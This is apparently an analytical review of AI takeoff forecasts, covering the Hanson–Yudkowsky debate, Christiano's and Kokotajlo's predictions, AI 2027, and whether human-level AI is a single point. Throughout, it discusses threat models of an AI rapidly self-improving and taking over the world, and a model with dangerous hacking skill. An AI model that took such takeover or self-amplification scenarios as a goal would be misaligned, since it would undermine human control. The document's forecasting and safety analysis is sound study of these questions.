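Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights. Hanson argued that twenty such insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough to take over the world. He put the improvement needed at 20 orders of magnitude, which would take about 67 doublings. He compared a mind to a city, where a better street plan helps but most of the value comes from getting many details right.

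Whether Yudkowsky or Hanson was right depends on what counts as an insight. Nearly all leading language models use one fairly simple network design, the transformer, and this favours Yudkowsky. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways, which the retrospective takes as support for Hanson. Some readers replied that the main difference was more computing power and the engineering needed to use it.

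The effect of each insight is easier to judge than the number of insights. Yudkowsky's forecast required insights that would each improve a system greatly almost at once. The transformer didn't give Google, where it was invented, a lead that competitors couldn't close, and it took years of larger training runs to get from it to anything like GPT-4. The insights that did come were valuable because many companies spent years building on them.

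#### Sharing

In 2008 almost every AI project had its own design, and Yudkowsky expected this to keep knowledge from moving between projects. He thought even two copies of one program would store what they learned about apples in incompatible ways if they learned it separately. He expected improvements to one AI's code to be even harder to pass on to an AI with different code. Hanson replied that new technologies, such as cars, usually start out with many designs and then settle on one, and that a common design would make sharing easy.

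AI designs did converge, which the retrospective counts clearly in Hanson's favor. An improvement to the transformer can help with speech and images as well as text, whoever discovers it. Researchers have also merged some networks by averaging their weights.

Several readers would have judged Yudkowsky more accurate than Hanson on this point. Averaging the weights of separate networks generally works only if the networks began with the same weights and shared the early part of their training. Companies rarely import what another company's model has learned, and usually train a new model from the beginning. That would have surprised someone who thought Hanson was predicting a trade in ready-made knowledge.

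Yudkowsky was right that raw weights from unrelated models don't mix well. Methods, however, spread through papers and through staff who change jobs, and Yudkowsky did allow that some abstract insights could be traded. A model's skills can also spread, because other developers can train on its answers, as hobbyists did with GPT-4 to improve Meta's freely available LLaMA models. Hanson was closer to the truth overall, because the spread of methods matters most for a local takeoff, and a rival that knows how the leader did something can usually do it too.

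#### A small team

In a live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky described a team much like the small AI groups of that time. It would make a few new discoveries, combine them with published ones and go to a basement to build an AI that could reprogram itself. Hanson compared this to Captain Nemo, who invents a submarine and much else with a handful of helpers on an island. He said this makes a good story, but real inventors depend on everyone else's inventions.

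The leading models so far have come from companies with thousands of employees or more money than almost any university, not from a small team in a basement. However, a large company could also produce a local takeoff. If its AI shot past every other, Yudkowsky would be right about the takeoff even though the AI didn't come from a basement. He wrote that he couldn't rule out an AI built by some large agency with a huge amount of hardware.

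### Scoring the debate

The 2023 retrospective puts Hanson a little ahead across all the predictions it considers. Its author could see a case for anything from a tie to a large lead for Hanson, though a tie would require giving a lot of weight to Yudkowsky being right about Cyc. Yudkowsky, however, has claimed that GPT-3 showed reality to be even further from Hanson's view than his own view was.

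One reader thought Yudkowsky had made a few major mistakes, such as dismissing large neural networks, but that the rest of his case could be repaired. Another wanted to leave most of the questions open, since both men were describing a period that hasn't arrived. A third criticized both men's predictions, arguing that if careful readers still can't agree on whether a prediction came true, it probably wasn't clear enough to count as one.

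Counting the premises separately also overstates Hanson's lead, because some of them overlap. If AI needs enormous computing power, a small team can't afford to build it, so the premises about computing power and team size are nearly one result. The premises about sharing and insight overlap in the same way, because an insight gives a project a lasting advantage only if the project can keep it private.

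A passage on page 275 is a better test because Yudkowsky said in advance what would count against him. He described an AI that mostly doesn't modify itself and that its programmers push to human level, then to the level of a very smart person, and then slightly further. He said his analysis would be wrong if that AI kept improving smoothly without taking off. He also thought it possible but unlikely that programmers would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability and that it would then be unable to continue by itself. He said this milder case would count against him to some degree.

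The milder case has more or less happened. Developers improved language models from well below the level of ordinary adults to above it in many kinds of work, and the models did not take over their own development meanwhile. The stronger case is harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra outperforms most specialists on research-level mathematics problems, but Yudkowsky meant a mind's general level of ability, and he expected the takeoff to begin when an AI could do AI theory as well as researchers do. Agents still fail at too much research for anyone to say that AI has reached that point without a takeoff.

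### How often the lead changes

If one project were starting to pull away, its developer should stay ahead by a growing margin. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Models whose weights anyone can download were about four months behind the best closed models.

Hanson had listed conditions that widen or narrow the winner's margin in a competition. The margin grows if each win makes the next more likely, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if competitors can see what the others are doing and build to common standards. The AI industry has had many leaks and a common design, so by his reasoning the lead should change often.

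The ups and downs so far count only mildly against Yudkowsky, because he expected "business as usual" competition to continue until some AI became good enough at AI research. They are little evidence of what happens after that point. The four-month gap calls for the same caution, because a short lag in time can mean a large difference in capability. Under the growth law with k at 2, a rival only six weeks behind could still be twelve times weaker at the critical moment.

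Epoch's count can also miss a lead that a company keeps secret. Yudkowsky suggested in 2011 that AI developers might hide their best ideas from competitors, as financial firms do. A developer that used its strongest model only for its own research would look ordinary to outsiders until it released something. Changes in which developer has the best public model are good evidence that no such advantage has yet lasted long enough to show up in products.

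### AI that does AI research

The feedback in Good's argument starts to matter when AI does a substantial share of the work of improving AI. Anthropic tries to measure that share. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it reported that its model Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from less than 1% in February.

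Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a reason to find it useful, but it also warns about rapid progress and might have preferred a lower number. Leading work under supervision also falls short of doing it alone. Still, the increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is large enough that substantial rating error wouldn't eliminate it.

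Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. A simple calculation shows why the two findings are compatible. Suppose AI does a fraction s of the work in no time at all, while people do the rest at their usual speed. Total speed then rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

With s at 0.26, the factor is 1.35, so research would go at most 35% faster, and less after counting the time people spend on supervision. Doubling the pace would need an s of at least 0.5, and a tenfold increase would need at least 0.9. The formula assumes that the amount and mix of work stay the same. If cheap AI labour lets researchers try many more experiments, progress could speed up by more than this, at least until they run short of computing power.

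Under this formula, a takeoff could also look slow for a long time. Automating the first 50% of research doubles the pace, but so does going from 90% to 95%. A company could automate most of its research with modest gains, then speed up sharply as it automated the last few tasks. But those tasks would presumably be last because they are the hardest for AI, and the strengths and weaknesses of current models suggest that choosing what to study will be among them.

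Independent evidence points to that weakness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome, so the problem wasn't limited to Claude.

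Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge someone else's answer to their own question too harshly. Newer models might also do better. But the pattern matches METR's finding that its staff had no use for the tests that models designed. Current agents can do much of the labour in research, while people still supply the judgement. In the growth law, this means that AI already contributes to its own improvement, but the part that people still do limits how strong the feedback can get.

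That limit may not last. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), a paper by more than 20 researchers reports tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI could automate research projects that last months. These extrapolations reflect the length of tasks more than the judgement they require, and a project that lasts months usually requires a lot of judgement. If the extrapolations are right anyway, people's share of research could fall quickly.

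Even full automation of AI research need not produce a local takeoff. It would begin inside a company that employs thousands of people and runs tens of thousands of agents, and its rivals would probably be automating their own research at about the same time. This looks more like Drexler's account, in which the feedback runs through research as a whole. Progress could still become concentrated in one company, as Yudkowsky forecast. A company that let its own researchers use a new model months before anyone else would be keeping its main improvements to itself, as UberTool planned to.

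### A more brain-like method

Most of the evidence against Yudkowsky's premises comes from language models, so it may not apply to a different kind of AI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes this argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects someone to discover a method that works more like the human brain and is far more powerful than today's models. He thinks much of Yudkowsky's original scenario would then hold, including an AI built in a basement.

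Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Humans invented language, science and industry without earlier texts to imitate, whereas language models got most of their abilities from human writing. Brains also keep learning from experience, which is what current models do worst. If the brain does all this with a fairly simple learning method, a program could too, and he thinks it would need surprisingly little computing power. An early version might look unimpressive beside a language model, but its developers could then need only a little more research to reach superintelligence, so the rest of the world would have almost no warning.

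In 2011, Yudkowsky offered some support for the claim of simplicity. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of which he took to be junk, and only part of the rest concerns the brain. The instructions for building a brain that can learn are therefore quite short. But short instructions can be very hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find these, and researchers have been looking for the brain's learning method for decades.

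Hanson's argument about culture is a more serious difficulty. Vast numbers of people, rather than any single brain, invented science over thousands of years, each generation learning from the one before. Hanson thought that a group of people with somewhat better brains, left alone in a forest, would still lose to the rest of us because of our accumulated knowledge. A brain-like AI could read that knowledge quickly. It would then rely on human writing, as language models do, though it might learn much more from each page.

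Language models could also make it harder for a small group to surprise everyone with a new method. If they become good at AI research, they may help find the method themselves, most likely at the companies that run the most agents. Even if a small group found it first, those companies would have far more computing power to copy it and scale it up. Byrnes answers that a method needing little hardware gives large companies less of an advantage, and that the final stage of development might be too short for anyone to catch up.

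Today's language models cannot refute a claim about a method nobody has found. The claim would become more believable if a system trained with little computing power and little human text began to learn a wide range of unfamiliar tasks and kept what it learned. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but it had the rules and a clear winner at the end of each game. For Byrnes to be right, a program would have to do something similar in a world that provides neither.

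## Forecasts drawn from existing trends

Byrnes's forecast depends on a method that nobody has found yet. Other forecasters look at how existing systems have been improving and predict what the next few versions will do.

Extending a trend takes less theory than reasoning about an ideal mind, but the forecaster still has to choose which trend. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano listed how long each doubling of the world economy has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, and later ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. Someone who extended that series in 1975 would have expected doublings every few years by now, but the next one took 20 years and the current one is taking longer. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* concludes that the record gives less reason to expect explosive growth than one might suppose.

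### Christiano's gradual takeoff

In "Takeoff speeds", an essay from February 2018, Christiano argued that AI would transform the economy well before anyone built a superintelligence. He reasoned that people who can build a powerful machine could usually have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and that it would already have been worth using. Similarly, he argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is great at it. In "Arguments about fast takeoff", he traced most of the disagreement about fast takeoff to differing views of what happens before powerful AI arrives.

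He also predicted, as a test of his view, that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Astral Codex Ten puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%. Neither has happened, so the test is unresolved. Even if growth rose to 19% a year now, a four-year doubling would not be complete until late 2030.

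Ordinary economic growth so far isn't evidence for Christiano's critics either. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay, Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. He therefore expected the economy to look normal in the years before superintelligence, as it has so far.

The test also measures something narrower than whether AI improves gradually. In a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano considered a simple economy in which AI can replace people perfectly. Suppose people produce 1 unit a year and AI produces A, which triples every year. Total output doubles within a year once

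1 + 3A = 2(1 + A)

so when A = 1. Four years earlier, A was only 1/81. Total output therefore rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years, and ordinary growth in what people produce takes it just past a doubling. If A quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling starts when A is 0.5, and output has grown by only half in the previous four years. That would count as a fast takeoff, although AI's output grew at a perfectly steady rate.

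Christiano thought AI's output was already growing more than threefold a year, and raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to 40–50%. However, he put most of this probability on cases close to the boundary between fast and slow, and less than 10% on a truly sudden jump. He also expected people and AI to produce more together than separately, which would slow the takeoff because people would remain a bottleneck. Another commenter thought this effect would be negligible. Whether the takeoff counts as fast or slow may also depend on how AI research is valued.

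AI companies' revenue may be a more useful early sign of takeoff speed. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI transformed the world, but much less certain if it reached only tens or hundreds of billions. Revenue is still far below tens of trillions. His forecast that useful, weaker AI would come first has held up, but it is too early to judge his forecast that this weaker AI would radically change the economy.

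### Kokotajlo's picture of 2026

*What 2026 looks like* (2021) made far more specific claims. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote a story about 2022, then one about 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He published it in August 2021, when GPT-3 was well known but more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo explained that he had written his story by repeatedly asking what the obvious next step was. Developers could train a model that predicts text to hold a conversation. The chatbot could then write notes to itself before answering, which people now call chain of thought. After that, several models could call on one another and check one another's work. Kokotajlo called these groups "bureaucracies", and they closely resemble today's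 agent frameworks.

| Subject | What he described in 2021 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Fun but erratic by 2022, then a large industry | Much the same | Right |
| Better answers | By 2025, running models for longer matters more than making them bigger | Models that reason at length | Right |
| Assistants | Useful for serious work in 2026 | Agents that browse and write code | Right |
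| Number of users | Hundreds of millions by 2026 | Billions, by his account | Too low |
| World economy | No faster growth from AI by 2026 | None visible | Right |
| Practice for agents | Games, especially Diplomacy | Mathematics, coding and web research | Wrong |
| Propaganda | Powerful AI persuasion and an internet split by ideology | Much less than he feared | Mostly wrong |
| Chip factories | Enough new ones to ease the shortage in 2024 | Delays, and a worse shortage | Wrong |

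Of these mistakes, the one about games is the most informative about the form AI takes. Kokotajlo expected developers to combine a pretrained model with reinforcement learning and, in 2025, reach expert play at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. He expected them to then train assistants on many more games. He was right about the combination, but the program Cicero played Diplomacy well as early as 2022, and developers later built useful agents by training models on mathematics, coding and web research problems. He now thinks he should have estimated the costs. Video games require a model to process many images, and few customers would pay much extra for a chatbot that plays Minecraft with them. A model's abilities therefore depend partly on what developers can sell, which a forecaster who considers only what is technically possible will miss.

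Kokotajlo is less sure how wrong he was about propaganda. He imagined separate internets for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia, including a "Christian Coalition" with its own email and social network. Nothing like this happened. But people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, so he thinks the effect of AI persuasion could be anywhere from negligible to as large as he predicted.

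*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) provides a check on the author's verdict on his own forecast by grading 35 of its claims about 2022 to 2024. The yearly figures add up to 19 claims fully right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. (The post gives the last two totals as 8 and 6 because of an addition error.) The share that was fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. Technical claims generally did better than claims about society.

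The grader spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition, so the counts are rough. The two evaluations differ on Kokotajlo's claim that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024. The 2025 grading lists it among his most impressive successes, while Collier counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year.

### *AI 2027*: pace and form

Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its summary, which Manuel reposted on the EA Forum, lists its sources as trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. For 2025 and 2026, the scenario mostly extends trends in AI agents, computing power and revenue. Then a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its programming, uses that automation to speed up its research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027.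 This last part is a version of Good's argument that starts from the extended trends.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had averaged about 65% of the predicted pace, with wide variation between measures. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve in the original graph, which contained an error, and 1.04 times the pace predicted by a corrected curve.

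*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, put the pace at roughly 70–90% in August and used 75% as a working figure. This doesn't necessarily mean progress sped up, because they had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. One of the lowest scores was for how much AI speeds up AI research, largely because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting date in 2025, not because progress had been slow since then.

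If progress runs at a fraction p of the scenario's pace, an event the scenario places m months after its publication in April 2025 should arrive after m/p months. The scenario places superintelligence at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, so it would arrive around May 2029 at 65% of the scenario's pace and around November 2028 at 75%. These dates assume a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff, which would delay the end of the takeoff to about mid-2030.

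Although progress has been slower than AI 2027 predicted, the forecasters judged most of their qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace. Companies advertised agents as personal assistants, and ChatGPT's agent appeared in July 2025 with a demonstration of booking a trip. As predicted, ordinary users mostly ignored such agents, while programmers found coding agents valuable despite their mistakes. The forecasters also called their early-2026 section, about automated coding, "very on-point".

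Some of these successes were easy. AI 2027 describes developers training a model to follow a written set of principles, which its authors acknowledge was already happening when they published it. Other predictions failed. AI 2027 put OpenBrain, its fictional leading company, three to nine months ahead of rivals, but by early 2026 its authors estimated that the real lead was at most two months. A commenter on the grading doubted that any company led overall, since different companies were ahead in different areas. AI 2027 also has China merging its AI projects in mid-2026, which the authors don't think has happened.

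The most important of these errors was failing to predict how narrow the lead would be, because the rest of the story depends on one company using its best AI to pull away. *AI 2027* differs from Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario in many ways, but like that scenario, it overestimated how concentrated progress would be. The self-improvement it forecasts isn't due until 2027, so nobody can check that part yet.

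### Method or timing

Forecasts drawn from existing trends have described language models more accurately than earlier forecasts did. But the forecasters who used trends had often already seen a language model, which gave them a large advantage.

| Forecast | Language models already in view | Period covered | Detail | Result on form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 | None like today's | Open-ended | Broad premises | Mixed, with Hanson somewhat ahead |
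| Christiano, 2018 | None like today's; GPT-2 came a year later | Open-ended | One numerical test | Open |
| Drexler, 2019 | GPT-2 came a month later | Open-ended | General claims about design | Right about fixed releases, wrong about separate systems |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | GPT-3 | Up to five years | 35 graded claims for the first three years | More than half fully right |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | ChatGPT and early agents | Under three years | Dated events and numbers | Right about coding agents, wrong about the size of the lead |

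A more detailed forecast is less likely to be entirely right. If each of 35 independent claims had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about one in 260,000. Kokotajlo therefore deserves credit for each specific claim in his story that came true, and the story's errors don't refute its other claims. Christiano made a single prediction about output, so he had far fewer ways to be wrong.

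Thane (2025), a LessWrong commenter, asked Kokotajlo whether he had made unusually good predictions or had just paid attention to the right technology before most people did. Kokotajlo recalled that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him the 2021 story seemed "about right". If so, insiders already expected much of what he wrote, and his contribution was partly to write it down. His accuracy also fell from 2022 to 2024, which suggests that being close to the events helped.

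Timing doesn't fully explain why some forecasts were more useful than others, though. In a discussion with Christiano only a month after Kokotajlo's story appeared, Yudkowsky called GPT-3's generality "weirdly shallow" and doubted that systems like it would transform the economy before someone found a more deeply general kind of AI. Kokotajlo considered the same model and asked what developers could do with it next, which led to a much more useful description of the following five years. The comparison is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, because he wasn't trying to describe the products of 2026 and his claim hasn't been settled.

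Later forecasts can also be wrong. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster scored their own earlier predictions, including one that AI probably wouldn't play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after months of play, and in June a newer Claude model finished another version in about 50 hours.

Extending existing trends can produce inaccurate forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, whose work on computing trends Kokotajlo used in 2021, came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But a review quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that she put progress in algorithms at 30% a year when it was 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200% to a 243-fold one. She had relied mainly on a study of one image-recognition task, where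 researchers had already found most of the easy improvements.

The best comparison would be a trend-based forecast, made before language models existed, of what form AI would take. Hanson, who drew on economic history, comes closest, and his results were mixed. He was largely right about computing power but expected brain emulations to come first. Extrapolating from trends seems to work well for predicting an existing kind of system a few years ahead, but there is little evidence that it can identify the next kind before anyone has built one.

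### Trends found afterwards

Yudkowsky's main objection to Christiano was that people can find a smooth trend behind almost any event once it has happened. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was already close to doing so. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but none was simply an 80% slower version of it. He predicted that after any fast takeoff, someone would cite earlier systems, perhaps even GPT-3, as signs that it was coming.

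He also argued that having most of the technology doesn't mean having most of the effect. AlphaGo used mostly familiar methods but broke the trend in Go. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. A rise from 5 to 15 might merit a paper in a minor journal, while a rise from 66 to 200 would change everything. The growth rate is the same in both years, but people would recognise the trend only after they knew what to measure.

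Christiano replied that developers are trying to make AI useful. Evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to do science, so a small change to their brains could produce a huge, unplanned gain. Companies constantly look for such gains and will take any easy improvement, which should leave fewer large ones to find. If this is right, usefulness is a reasonable measure to choose in advance, because companies are working to increase it. The reply is weaker for abilities that nobody is trying to improve or knows how to measure.

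Kokotajlo's grading of his own predictions shows how easily hindsight can change a result. In 2025 he half-jokingly suggested that his prediction of a divided internet might be on track, because Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Donald Trump had created Truth Social. In 2026 he counted the same prediction as a failure, noting that plenty of left-wing users were still on Musk's site. He could make this correction because his 2021 text described separate networks in enough detail to compare with the real ones. He had also challenged critics to produce a story of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

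*AI 2027* makes a similar claim about continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as it works. Current models lack this ability, but its authors noted in a reply to a reader that they had placed it in early 2027, so its absence isn't a miss yet. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would be due around autumn 2027. But a flexible pace can excuse almost any delay, because until the event happens, no one can tell whether it is late or will never come. The prediction can fail only if the authors set a deadline in advance.

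## Whether human level is a single point

*AI 2027* forecasts the arrival of continual learning separately from that of coding and research. Many earlier writers instead pictured intelligence as a single line with all of humanity on one short stretch of it, so an AI moving along the line would pass everyone at nearly the same time.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

The best-known version of this line is in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He wrote that intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein because people ordinarily deal only with other people. His own drawing puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end and continues far to the right. He argued that the village idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so their brains differ at most in minor ways. When he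 showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be far to the right.

In a TED talk excerpted by CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, Bostrom compared AI to a train that doesn't stop at "humanville station". He imagined AI needing many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee's, and more again to reach the village idiot's, then passing Ed Witten, a leading theoretical physicist, "a few moments later".

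Yudkowsky's drawing shows distances between brain designs and gives no speeds, so it isn't yet a forecast. Getting from the drawing to Bostrom's timetable takes four premises:

1. General ability lies on one scale, and mice, people and machines all have a place on it.
2. The human part of the scale is short compared with the distance AI has to cover to get there.
3. AI moves along the scale at a steady or rising rate.
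4. Nothing makes AI slow down when it reaches people.

If all four claims are true, AI of roughly human ability will exist only briefly. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's forecasts of one very powerful agent relied on this argument the most. Hanson didn't need it, because an emulation starts at one person's level and stays near it. Drexler didn't need it either, because the AI services he described improve one at a time.

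### Whether ability fits on one scale

The argument from anatomy would also imply that mice are close to Einstein in intelligence. A reader at Overcoming Bias, who meant to support Yudkowsky, pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, which puts even a mouse near Einstein in the space of brain designs. But a mouse and Einstein differ enormously in what they can do, so if their designs are close, similar design is a poor guide to similar ability. Another reader didn't accept that intelligence was a single quantity.

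Bostrom's ordering of intelligence levels is easier to check. He expected AI to reach mouse level, meaning it could find its way through cluttered surroundings as well as a mouse can, many years before it reached human level. Language models solved research-level mathematics problems before reaching that mouse level. According to Prunty and colleagues, even highly capable systems are still fragile at perceiving and acting in visually complex places. A language model therefore has no single position on Bostrom's line, because it would have to be both near the physicist Edward Witten and behind the mouse.

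A defender could reply that the mouse was only an illustration, and that a robot running different software might get through the clutter. One can also always average a system's abilities and call the result its position on the scale, but such an average, like a benchmark score, is much better for comparing models with one another than for comparing them with people.

### How long AI takes to cross the human range

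Katja Grace, founder of the research project AI Impacts, looked at how long AI took to get from the level of a game's worst human players to that of its best. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* says that chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better players before one surpassed Kasparov. AI Impacts has since collected the time AI took to cross the human range in other tasks, and puts chess at around 50 years.

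| Task | Time to reach the bottom of the human range | Time to cross the range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | | About 50 years |
| Go | Up to 19 years | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | | About 20 years |
| Recognising images | More than 14 years | 3 years |

Premise 2 implies that the last column should be much smaller than the one before it. According to the dates in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), it was at least one and a half times as large in Go. Image recognition fits the premise much better. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers a test that allows five guesses at what a picture shows. Programs took over 14 years to match a person who hadn't practised, and three more years to match one who had.

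How sudden a crossing looks depends on the starting point. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), which compares Grace's data with Yudkowsky's drawing, notes that Go programs took twenty years to improve from weaker than children to stronger than any adult. Yet just six months before Lee Sedol's 4–1 defeat in March 2016, no program had ever won a fair game against a professional. Someone who started watching near the end would have seen a crossing as sudden as the one Bostrom illustrates with his train.

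One reader of AI Impacts objected that these ranges may have little to do with general intelligence. A neural network trained on language and then trained further on British history will answer history questions much better without becoming much more intelligent in general. Similarly, the best chess players may mainly be the best trained, and Einstein would have been at the bottom of the range in his first game.

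This is a good defence of Yudkowsky's drawing but a weaker one of Bostrom's timetable. Witten's ability comes partly from decades of studying physics, and an AI has to learn that physics too. Language models learn much of it in pretraining, by reading more physics than any physicist could. They can therefore have an expert's knowledge while lacking abilities that every beginner has, and neither the drawing nor the timetable allows for such a system.

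In mathematics, the models crossed the human range quickly. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and Hendrycks and colleagues later scored it four out of ten in the subject, well below an educated adult. About three and a half years after GPT-4's release, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier. The models still haven't reached human level at storing lasting memories, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

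So AI crosses the human range separately in each ability, and it is near human level overall from the start of the first crossing to the end of the last. Suppose there are ten abilities, AI takes one year to cross the human range in each, and it starts on a new one every year. The near-human period then lasts ten years, although each crossing is quick. Premises 2, 3 and 4 can hold for each ability separately without making that period short.

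Chess shows why progress can also seem to slow down near human level. Programs were better than people at short tactical sequences for years before they were better at chess overall, because they were weak at long-term strategy. Early programs won games through tactics, but programs playing champions lost because of their strategy, which had improved more slowly. The same should be true of any job that needs several abilities. The short evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and humans wouldn't reveal this effect, since the two species probably share many weaknesses. A method closer to the brain's, such as Byrnes expects, might cross the human range faster because it would share more of people's weaknesses.

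### Yudkowsky and Bostrom on language models

Yudkowsky said in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that GPT-4 had been in a "weird, near-human space" for longer than he had pictured. He had come to expect somewhat more of this, with strange results.

He also believed he had given too little thought to machines that have some abilities and lack others, a mistake he thought he could have predicted. Abilities always arrive in some order, he explained, but a machine that has all of them is much easier to imagine. He added that even in 2012 he wouldn't have named language models as the way forward, and that they were more "uncannily semi-human" than he could fairly have forecast then.

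The concession was limited. When Patel asked how his model of intelligence had changed, Yudkowsky answered, "Very little." He still expected a rapid takeoff once AI could build better AI systems than people can, and when Patel asked how long the near-human period would last, he shrugged. GPT-4 had made him more worried in one respect. He used to doubt that making the same kind of network larger would be enough, but he was no longer willing to say that GPT-6 wouldn't end the world. GPT-6 Astra has since come out and hasn't ended the world, but this doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, who had only declined to rule that outcome out.

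Bostrom's comments on language models have less to do with his timetable and are much weaker evidence of a change of mind than Yudkowsky's interview. In a New York Times interview quoted by Futurism, he said that calling the models' output regurgitated text doesn't do them justice, and he credited them with "glimpses of creativity, insight and understanding". He also thought that sentience comes in degrees and that some AI assistants might plausibly have a little of it. A system partway to understanding would be expected to show glimpses of it, so the remark fits a gradual approach to human level, but it doesn't indicate how long he expected that approach to last.

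### One dangerous skill

Two systems at the same point on the single scale can also differ in how dangerous they are, even though the scale suggests that AI becomes dangerous when it reaches or passes human level. For example, two systems might be scored on ten abilities, with 0 as the level of a competent professional. One scores 0 on everything, while the other scores 9 at breaking into computers and −1 on the other nine abilities. Both average 0, but a hospital's security staff would be right to worry much more about the second.

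A better measure starts from what somebody might do with the system. If a plan p requires certain abilities and the weakest of them limits it, the most damaging plan open to the system has strength

D = maxₚ minᵢ xᵢ

where i runs over the abilities that p requires and x is the system's score on each. For a plan that requires only breaking in, the second system has a strength of 9. For a plan to break into a power company and then run it, the strength is −1. The formula is crude, since an extraordinary ability can sometimes make up for a missing one. It does show why a criminal changes the calculation. If the criminal chooses the target and launders the money, those abilities drop out of the minimum and the system's weaknesses stop protecting anyone.

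OpenAI already makes safety decisions by rating each dangerous capability separately, under its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first "High" model in cybersecurity, as a precaution. In August it said it couldn't rule out the next level, "Critical", for Astra, and on 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model. It restricted Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

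OpenAI didn't have to decide whether Astra was superhuman in general before doing any of this. "Critical" is a threshold for possible harm, so a model can reach it without beating every human hacker. Astra is also capable in other areas, so its abilities are less uneven than the imaginary system's. But the first Critical model came only about seven months after the first High one, and a company waiting for agreement about general human-level AI would not yet have acted.

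The same reasoning applies to takeoff. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed thinking about self-amplifying abilities, which help to create more of themselves. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate. A system could have it without matching people in most other ways, so a long period of uneven abilities isn't necessarily safe. However, taking over the world would presumably need more than one skill, so the missing abilities still matter for that kind of danger.

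### Whether human-level AI already exists

Four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in a 2026 comment in Nature that it does. They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. In an article for the university, Erika Johnson explains that they judge models as one would judge a person, by increasingly demanding evidence:

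- At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
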